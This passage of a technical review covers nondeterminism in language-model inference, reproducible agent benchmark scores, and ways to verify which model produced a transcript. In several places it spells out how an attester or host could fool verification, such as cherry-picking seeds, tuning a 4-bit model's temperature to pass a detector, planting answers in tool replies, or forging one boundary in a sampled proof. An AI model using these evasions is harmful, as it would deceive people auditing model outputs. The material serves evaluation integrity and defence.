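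These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest logit, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the model is choosing an ingredient to follow sugar and flour, and assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding reverses their order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often near-ties occurred in 2.6 million tokens from three models. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the second most probable. At about one position in 10,000, it was at most 0.1% more probable. Agents often write thousands of tokens per task, so their outputs will include some near-ties.

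Once a single token differs between two runs, the model continues from a different text in each. Gond and colleagues processed 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and then the two texts quickly diverged. If the changed token is part of an agent's command, the agent may open a different file and do the rest of the task differently.

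The variation that a user sees comes from other users' traffic, which changes how the server batches requests. This happens on servers with graphics chips and on those with other kinds of processor. A server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches. Another common explanation is chance timing, in which the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. This happens in some operations, through atomic addition, but generating text with a language model rarely involves them. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same bits every time.

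### Fixing the order of addition

One remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The result for one request then does not depend on how many others the server processes with it, a property called batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

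Using a fixed order slows the model down because no single order suits every batch size. On a smaller model, the lab's first version took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers and an improved version took 42, compared with 26 for the ordinary kernels. Others sometimes quote the article's figure of about a 20% loss as the overall slowdown, but it covers only matrix multiplication.

Later measurements vary widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant kernels, processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second on bulk work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) attributes a similar figure, about 34%, to SGLang's own developers. Zhao and colleagues tested larger models with vLLM, another popular serving program, and measured losses of up to 74%.

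Mixed traffic is worse, because one request that needs an exact repeat slows every other request in its batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the total fell to about 415, which they report as a 56% loss. A host has little reason to slow service for all its customers so that a few testers can get exact repeats.

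However, these losses may partly reflect how little time engineers have spent on the new kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". Splitting one long request across several cores normally speeds up text generation, but it changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that gives each request to a single core and another that spreads it over several, and designed the second to add in exactly the same order as the first. It calls the remaining overhead of batch invariance in generation negligible. The report's section on kernels gives no percentage for the overhead, and DeepSeek is describing its own system, so this mainly suggests that a company willing to write kernels for its particular model can avoid a large loss.

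Two other methods keep most of the ordinary kernels. Both rely on these kernels usually producing the same result for a request at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast, variable way and then checks them. After a set number of tokens, it recomputes them in a fixed-size batch, where the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one and continues from there. The user sees only checked tokens. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The system checks only requests that require an exact repeat, so in the test with 11 requests the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

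CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, needs no check. It reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. This advantage disappears on a quiet server because so much work is wasted on dummy entries. With only one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch beyond 64 places.

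The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs an exact repeat, as in a test that an attester runs on its own server. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload. Zhao and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system, found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The choice of model may explain this, since Gond's team used one with 8 billion parameters. Zhao's team found that LLM-42 discarded about 18% of its tokens on a model of that size but 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a small rounding difference can send a token through a different sub-network, which causes a much larger change. Many large models have this design, so CoRun looks like the better choice for an attester running a long test on its own server, and LLM-42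 for a host that occasionally gets a request for an exact repeat.

### Whether a "deterministic mode" is deterministic

Other things vary on a server besides batch size. The server may read a long prompt in one go or in pieces. It may reuse saved work on text it has already processed, or discard that work when memory runs short and compute it again. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang give identical logits under all of these conditions. They tried each program with two alternative kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

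With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with a kernel written in the Triton language, failed almost completely when the team compared logits computed during generation with logits computed from the same text given as a prompt. With Gemma 3 4B, no combination passed any of the four tests. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the logits were identical bit for bit.

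| Deterministic mode, with Gemma 3 4B | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Text generated or read as a prompt | Saved work reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

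Unequal logits do not always lead to different tokens, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug, but the results still mean that an attester cannot rely on the name of a setting. A short trial on the same model and chip, with the same prompts sent alone and in busy batches, would reveal most of these failures before the test begins. The trial should compare logits as well as text, because differences in logits can be found with far fewer tokens. Zhao and colleagues validated CoRun on 32 prompts per model with answers of at most eight tokens. Matching text would be weak evidence at that length, since the Feynman answers did not differ until the 103rd token, but the team also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly.

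In response to the failures, Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always produce identical logits and tokens, up to the length of the shorter output, regardless of what else the server has done. The definition holds the model, software and hardware fixed. They built a serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to establish that it meets the definition. The proof shows that the scheduling and the saved work never change what a kernel receives, and that each kernel always performs the same operations in the same order. It assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler that translates the kernels for the chip. In tests, Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more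 slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

### Recording the conditions instead

An attester can also leave the kernels alone and write down everything that affects the order of addition. Cankaya tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and another common program, on rented NVIDIA chips, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated calculations matched bit for bit as long as these conditions stayed the same:

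- the type of chip
- the software, including the version of every library and kernel
- the model's weights and the number format in which the host stores them
- the way the host divides the model among several chips
- the batch size at each step

Two chips of the same type gave identical results even when rented from different companies, so a second tester does not need the attester's own machine. Moving between two closely related versions of NVIDIA's software changed nothing on one type of chip, but moving between older versions changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

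The exception was a group of kernels for models whose weights the host has compressed to small integers. Some of these kernels use atomic addition, which makes their results depend on chance timing. In the same compressed format, Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one kernel and identical results with another. Of the models Cankaya tested at full length on several chips, only Kimi-K2-Thinking failed to repeat its output, because it used such a kernel. An attester can usually avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel, but has to know which one the software uses.

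This method barely slows the server, which only has to log one extra number per step. If the server reads prompts and generates text in the same batch, it must also log which requests were at which stage and how long each one was. The extra work falls to the second tester, who has to recreate the same batches. An attester can make this easier by processing one request at a time, but Gond and colleagues note that this severely reduces a server's throughput. All of Cankaya's experiments used NVIDIA hardware.

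### Repeating a result on a different chip

A second tester may not have the same type of chip, and chip types differ in how they round and in the order in which they add numbers. Cooper and colleagues gave three models the same problems at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and test, the text differed between at least two of the chip types on 31% to 100% of the problems.

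Their remedy, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition in the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, and uses only operations that follow a common rounding standard. It removed every difference in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still differed, which the team traced to an attention kernel they had left unchanged. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. LayerCast greatly reduces rounding differences but does not fix the order of addition, and it left differences in up to 0.51% of problems. This fits the team's finding that the number of changed tokens falls only in proportion to the rounding error. Ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changes, and only exact agreement brings the number to zero.

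In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) aim to keep a model's final answer the same without requiring identical bits. They found that most of the error arises when one kernel rounds its result to 16 bits before passing it to the next. Their method, HEAL, preserves extra digits at those points. They tested it on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using two NVIDIA chips and one from AMD. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 8 and 17% of answers differed from a 32-bit reference. With HEAL, at most 0.1% did. Each token took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as with 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 4.2 to 13.1 times as long for full 32-bit arithmetic. That level of agreement would be enough to confirm which tasks an agent passed, but not to compare transcripts token by token.

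Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because integers have the same sum in any order. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converts a model's weights to integers and runs it entirely in integer arithmetic. A small language model gave bit-identical logits on two families of processor, ARM and x86. A model with 107 billion parameters gave the same output when split across three machines as it did on one. Karim's evidence that ordinary processors and graphics chips agree covers only a single matrix operation, not a whole model. The method is also slow. Even with its fastest settings, the small model took 11.4 seconds to process 512 tokens. The integer version also differs slightly from the original model. On a trial text, the two versions gave the same most likely next token at 509 of 512 positions. A score for one version therefore only approximates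 a score for the other, and an attester who used this method would have to name the integer version in the record. The paper is a preprint from Pelloran, the company that makes the software.

### The agent's environment

All these methods are meant to produce the same output for the same prompt. But an agent's prompt includes whatever its tools have returned so far, so a change in the environment changes the prompt. Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem by accident because the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different chips, although the chips would have agreed had the date stayed the same. The team then used the same date in all its experiments.

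This kind of change can enter an agent's run in many more places. A search engine returns new results, a directory listing shows the times at which files changed, or a tool runs slowly enough to exceed a time limit. The attester can remove much of this variation by running the test offline from a saved image, with the clock set to a fixed time. If the agent needs the web, the attester can record every response and replay it to the second tester's agent. Replay works well if the model's output is also exactly reproducible, because the agent then makes the same requests in the same order. Otherwise, one changed token can lead the agent to request a page that the attester didn't save. Replay also makes the second tester depend on the attester's copy of the web.

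### What a hosted service allows

A caller or attester who runs a model with public weights can therefore get exact repeats by accepting slower processing or keeping careful records. On a hosted service, the caller can do almost none of this, because they don't choose the chip, kernels, numerical precision or batch size, and usually can't find out what they were. Gond and colleagues note that deterministic modes are still used mostly for debugging and verification.

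Some services accept a seed or a temperature, but these settings control only the sampler. Joshi and colleagues cite documentation from 2024 in which OpenAI offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a label that helps users notice changes on the company's side, but promised only "mostly consistent" results. Such settings can differ by provider and model, so an attester should check the documentation for the exact version on the day of the test.

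An attester can easily check whether a service gives exact repeats by sending it the same prompt several times. In the Feynman test, two long answers to the same prompt at temperature zero would have differed more than nine times out of ten. A few identical answers are weaker evidence than differing ones, because server load may have been equally low each time, so the attester should send requests at both busy and quiet hours. If the answers differ, the attester can offer readers only a statistical repeat.

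LLM-42 lets a user mark individual requests as needing exactly repeatable output, and a host that adopted it could charge extra for those requests. An outsider could then repeat a public test token for token while the model's weights stayed secret, as long as the host kept the same model, software and type of chip in service.

### A repeatable run is still one draw

Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of getting the same output twice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a single run at temperature zero shows only one of those answers. They report that such tests underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail, because some abilities and some dangerous answers appear only across many samples. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 2% of its attempts at a task, a single attempt will probably go well, and exact repeats of that attempt will then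 go well too. Joshi and colleagues would prefer testers to check that the whole distribution of answers is stable, which is close to what a statistical repeat does.

This is a good argument against testing with one answer, but a tester can collect many answers and still make each one repeatable. The tester can run the agent at the temperature it will have in real use, giving it each task 100 times with a different seed each time. The agent with the 2% fault would then have about an 87% chance of showing it at least once. The results show how much the agent's behaviour varies, and anyone with the same setup can repeat each attempt token for token.

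The choice of seeds then needs a safeguard. If an agent has a 92% chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks, an attester who secretly tries 20 seeds has a better than even chance of finding one with a score of 97 or more. Anyone who repeats the run with that seed will get the same score, but a reader who tries a few other seeds will soon see that it was lucky. An attester can prevent this doubt by first publishing the hash of the run plan and then taking the seeds from a source nobody can predict, such as the next public lottery draw.

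## Checking that the named model produced the output

Seeds from a public draw stop an attester from choosing a lucky run, but the attester could still run a different model and sign a strong model's transcripts under a weak model's name. A host can also mislead an honest attester by answering some requests with a cheaper model, or with a copy of the right model stored in fewer bits, to save money. Either way, the transcript looks normal. The verifier, who wants to check it, has the text, the record and perhaps a copy of the named model.

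### Why the check needs some tolerance

The simplest check is to generate part of the text again. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) gave a model the original prompt and the recorded answer up to some point, let it continue, and compared the new tokens with the recorded ones. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.59 seconds, while regenerating the whole answer took 32.13 seconds. Several verifiers can share the work by checking random segments. If a forger has altered two of 20 segments, ten verifiers who each check two have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. But the method accepts only identical tokens, so honest output failed when the team generated it on one type of NVIDIA chip and checked it on another.

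Rounding causes these failures and most of the variation between honest runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured rounding's effect on the probabilities that four models gave to each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Honest runs therefore disagree mostly where more than one token had a substantial probability.

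A verifier could allow for this by accepting any token that its own copy of the model considers reasonably likely. Honest transcripts would then pass, but so would many others, since there are often several likely tokens and a similar model tends to choose among the same ones. A stricter version measures how improbable the tokens are on average (their cross-entropy). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, defeated this version by running a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusting its temperature until the average matched that of the original model. The detector then did little better than guessing.

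### Replaying the random choices

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", uses the seed to remove most of this freedom. Anyone who has the seed can recompute the noise that the serving program added to the logits, so the verifier can work out which token the named model should have picked at every position:

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. The copy reads the recorded tokens instead of writing its own, so one early difference does not change everything after it. Reading is also often three to five times as fast as writing.
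2. The verifier computes the noise from the seed, scales it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one that the copy would have chosen.
3. The verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from that highest total. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
4. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

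Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "eggs" and 7.30 for "butter". If the transcript has "butter", the gap is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If it has "salt", with a total of 4.10, the gap is 3.21, and rounding rarely causes a gap that large.

In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. Karvonen and colleagues then altered one setting at a time to see how many tokens the method needed to detect the change. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The values count only cut-offs that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches.

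| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Saved work on earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline figure, near-perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is based on a more lenient measure that includes cut-offs that produce more false accusations. The method missed the small change in temperature because the honest baseline combined runs on several kinds of chip. When the verifier used the same chip type and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

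These experiments did not test replacing the named model with a different one. A different model should be easier to catch than a 4-bit copy of the named model, and a stronger model should be no harder to catch than a weaker one, because the gap measures difference from the named model, not quality. The verifier should check each transcript separately, since an attester could use the named model for 95 tasks and a stronger one for the five that the named model fails. An agent's transcript is usually long enough for this check.

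A single altered token is much harder to catch. In honest runs of Qwen3 8B, about five tokens in 10,000 were ones the verifier's copy could not have sampled, so a 4,000-token transcript would normally contain about two. An attester could therefore change the one token that decides an answer, let the right model continue from there, and leave a transcript with a normal average gap. The verifier should also read the tokens with the largest gaps and check whether the result depends on any of them.

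The verifier also has to decide what counts as running the model honestly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, running the correct weights in a different program (Hugging Face's) produced gaps comparable to those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from their main baseline and let users decide whether such a difference is acceptable. An attester can settle this in advance by naming the serving software in the record.

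DiFR requires the model's weights and, at any temperature above zero, a host that accepts a seed and uses a known method to turn it into noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone can already test a host that serves a public model. In November 2025 the team tried this on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. An older prompt format probably explains much of the difference for two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, so a large gap alone is not evidence of fraud. Passing at temperature zero doesn't prove a host is honest either, since it could use the right model only for those requests.

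If the host cooperates, the verifier needs far fewer tokens. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the host sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers along with the text, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. The host has to run the right model over the text to produce valid fingerprints, so it saves nothing by cheating. But the fingerprints don't prove that the named model wrote the text, because an attester could run that model over a stronger model's answers and publish valid fingerprints.

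### Comparing whole sets of answers

The weights of many leading models are secret, so outsiders cannot use DiFR on them. They can instead send many prompts to the service and to a reference they trust, then test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) sets out the main method, which measures how similar two answers are, position by position. If the service and the reference run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source. If they are reliably less similar, the models or their settings differ.

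With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of answers produced by the weights published by Meta, the models' developer.

For a secret model, the natural reference is the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this comparison to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One of them sold answers as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini that differed from the official ones on both a mathematics test and a science test. According to the study, a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because it covers only the sampled prompts. The comparison also cannot reveal that a developer has quietly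 changed its own model, since the reference changes too. An attester can guard against that by saving answers from the days of the test for later comparison.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the cost of sampling by using single-token answers. When asked to choose at random, models choose some numbers too often and show other biases, which differ enough between models to help identify them. The method needs only the text of the answers. However, a host might learn to recognise these unusual requests and send them to the genuine model.

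*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid recognisable patterns of requests. For each prompt, the verifier takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, gives each a numerical score, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread. The method requires the weights but no seed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it does not reliably distinguish an 8-bit copy from the original, which DiFR can do within a few thousand tokens.

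A host that substitutes another model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case for models with public weights. It uses a local copy of the named model to measure how surprising each answer is. It then adjusts one temperature for the whole batch, to allow for settings an honest host hasn't disclosed, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

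With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests, set to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions on short answers. *API-TAIL* did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected the substitution when a tenth of requests went to the older release, and detected it only 7% of the time when a quarter did.

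This matters for an attested score because ten more passes out of 100 tasks would raise it from 82% to 92%. The method needs only text, so a verifier could try it on saved transcripts. The verifier would need to recalibrate it first, because the experiments used answers of at most 400 tokens, not long agent runs.

### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof could show that a model with secret weights produced an output, without relying on statistics. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that prevents it from changing them later. The host then runs the model and produces a file that anyone can use to confirm that the output follows from the prompt and those weights. If the file reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

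The obstacle is the time a proof takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. A model normally makes one pass per token, so at that rate an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove. The actual time may grow more slowly with length. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong doubled the maximum length from 8 to 16 tokens on a small model, and proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds because most of the work depends on the weights.

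Lim and Yong further reduce the work of proving by having the host prove only a sample of the computation. They divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The host first commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next, which fixes them before a random draw decides which chunks it must prove. The host must always prove the first and last chunks, because these connect the run to its prompt and answer.

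A single inference took about 13.9 hours, and checking the proof took 46.3 seconds. Sealing and proving took only 21 minutes of the inference time. The rest was spent running the model in integer arithmetic, which the proof system requires. The run could handle at most eight tokens, far fewer than an agent needs for any real task.

The proof covered five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fraud. Replacing the whole model would make many chunks false, and if half were false, three random picks would include a false one about 88% of the time. But a forger can invent the numbers at a single boundary and compute everything else honestly, which makes only two chunks false and leaves less than a 4% chance of detection.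 This saves little computation, so a host that wants to cut costs gains almost nothing. An attester who wants a particular answer might find it worthwhile, although Lim and Yong do not claim that a forger can obtain every answer this way.

As with seeds, the draw has to come from a source the host cannot influence. Otherwise the host can seal a false run, see which chunks the draw selects, and try again until it selects none of the false ones. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

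Even a proof of every chunk would verify only the integer version of the model, not the original. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions. Lim and Yong have not measured this agreement for the 70-billion-parameter model. They also do not claim that their system, which their company intends to deploy, is zero-knowledge. An enclave would avoid most of the overhead of proving but would require trust in the chip's maker.

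### Promising a degree of repeatability

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a check for verifiers who can call the named model but do not have its weights. They rerun the model on the recorded input with the recorded seed and compare the two outputs. Each agent's certificate would include a reproducibility commitment, which states how closely a rerun will match the recorded output. At the "full" level, the two outputs must be identical. At the "statistical" level, the share of character positions at which they have the same character must reach a threshold, which is 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. An agent without this commitment loses one level of trust.

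Prose needs such a low threshold because the model writes new text in the rerun instead of following the recorded text. One extra word near the start shifts every later character. The DiFR experiments found a 98% match when the model was fed the recorded tokens. Zhou cites this figure as evidence that models nearly repeat themselves, but Zhou's check does not feed in the recorded tokens. In Zhou's tests, nine models at temperature zero had an average match of 0.538 with their own earlier answers. Individual models' averages ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

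Outputs from different models matched each other at 0.114 on average. Zhou describes this as well below the prose threshold, but the threshold is 0.10. The average covers six kinds of task, so the figure for prose alone may be lower. Even so, a match of 0.10 cannot establish which model wrote a piece of prose. Two unrelated English passages agree at roughly 7% of positions by chance, because spaces and a few letters are so common. The threshold can exclude only an output that has almost nothing in common with the rerun.

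A better cut-off would not solve the problem. With the best one Zhou found across all tasks, 0.146, the share of honest reruns rejected and the share of impostors accepted still add up to about 43%. More checks do not help much either. Zhou proves that passing 50 checks on randomly chosen prompts gives 99% confidence that an agent would fail on at most 8.9% of such prompts. But with the prose threshold, an agent fails only if its match is below 0.10, and many impostors would score higher.

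The threshold for code is more useful. Two long programs that match at 98% of positions very probably have the same origin, although short or formulaic answers can coincide. Different models were hardest to tell apart on tasks that asked for JSON, a rigid data format. Zhou found that reruns of code tended to match either above 0.95 or below 0.5, so an honest agent can also fail. A pass on code is therefore good evidence that the named model produced it, but a failure is weak evidence that it didn't.

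### What a genuine transcript leaves open

Checks that replay a transcript don't verify the recorded input, which includes the replies of the agent's tools. An attester could therefore plant the right answer in one of those replies. The named model would still have produced the output, so DiFR would find nothing wrong. Zhou proves a related result for chains of agents. If nobody can verify one agent's output, replaying the later agents shows only that they correctly processed what they received. A verifier therefore also needs to rerun the tools from the saved environment, or at least compare the recorded replies with it.

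Identifying the model does not show that the test was fair or the run typical. An attester can choose tasks that suit the agent. If the seeds were not fixed in advance, the attester can also publish only a lucky run, and every token in it will still pass the check. A reader needs the scores of the other runs to tell whether a score of 92 was typical.

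## Checking a score when every run differs

When an agent's transcripts differ from run to run, a second tester can still try to reproduce its average score. If the agent has a fixed chance of passing each task, its average score over many runs will be close to the average of those chances, whoever does the testing. The testers can calculate from their records how closely two honestly reported averages should agree, but detecting a small difference takes many runs, and running an agent is expensive.

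### How much honest scores vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 transcripts. Although the setup stayed the same across the ten runs, the best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Across combinations, the standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

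Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more repeatable. In four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was higher at zero than at the temperature the model's developer recommends, and in the other two it was the same. With only ten runs each, the increases may be due to chance. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the lower temperature also cut the average score on one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. An attester who chose temperature zero to make that score more repeatable would have tested a worse agent than the one callers would use, with no gain in repeatability.

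The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview on the same scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, the model had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites, in two runs at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

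These swings are small compared with the effect of the scaffold. Devstral-2, another of the models, averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. If a second tester's score is 20 points lower than the attester's, the cause is much more likely to be a difference in setup than chance.

### Passing once and passing every time

When an agent attempts each task several times, there are two common ways to summarise the results besides the average. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If c of m recorded attempts at a task passed, the estimates for that task are

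pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. For a task passed in five of ten attempts, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% all five times (pass^5). For Devstral-2 on its better scaffold, the three figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. All three measures are accurate, but they suit different uses. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and retry after a wrong one will get something close to pass@5. Someone who lets the agent work unattended needs pass^5. Retrying also helps on long office tasks. In Shi, Li and colleagues' *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, taking the best of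 three attempts raised the partial-credit scores of four models by roughly 8 points overall.

The two measures also show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of passing each task, it would pass 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must pass some tasks nearly always and others almost never. This uneven distribution affects how far two honestly reported scores can differ.

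### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two testers each run an agent n times, and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of s. Each tester's average has a standard error of s/√n, which is its typical distance from the true rate. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

Testers usually treat a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. Two honest averages for the same agent would differ by that much only 5% of the time. Call this threshold z_a. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, however, the testers would detect it only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To detect it 80% of the time, they need the true difference, d, to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, called z_b. This gives

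d = (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n),

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each tester needs 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8 runs, rounded up to nine, to detect a difference of 2 points. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 35.3 runs, rounded up to 36.

Bjarnason and colleagues' 120 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million per run. For the two models they ran on their own hardware, each run used about 44 NVIDIA A100 GPU-hours. The table applies the formula to a test of that size.

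| True difference | Runs by each tester | Tokens for each tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 7.7 billion |
| 2 points | 9 | 1.9 billion |
| 5 points | 2 | 0.4 billion |
| 10 points | 1 | 0.2 billion |

A large lie is therefore cheap to expose even though every run differs, so lying still carries the risk of exposure, which is part of Mittal's c. Exposing a one-point lie would cost the same reader 36 times as much as exposing a ten-point lie.

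The formula requires far more runs when a test has only one task, because luck can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They scored each program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and model made 52 attempts each. The averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of a single pairing's attempts, 0.0107. When two agents using the same model were compared on three attempts each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts each, depending on the model. A caller who tries two agents three times each on one task learns very little about which is better, unless the difference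 is large.

### A disputed score

Suppose an attester runs an agent once on 200 public tasks and reports that it passed 70%. A reader runs the same agent once on the same tasks and gets 64%. The attester attributes the gap to chance, but the reader suspects the attester inflated the score.

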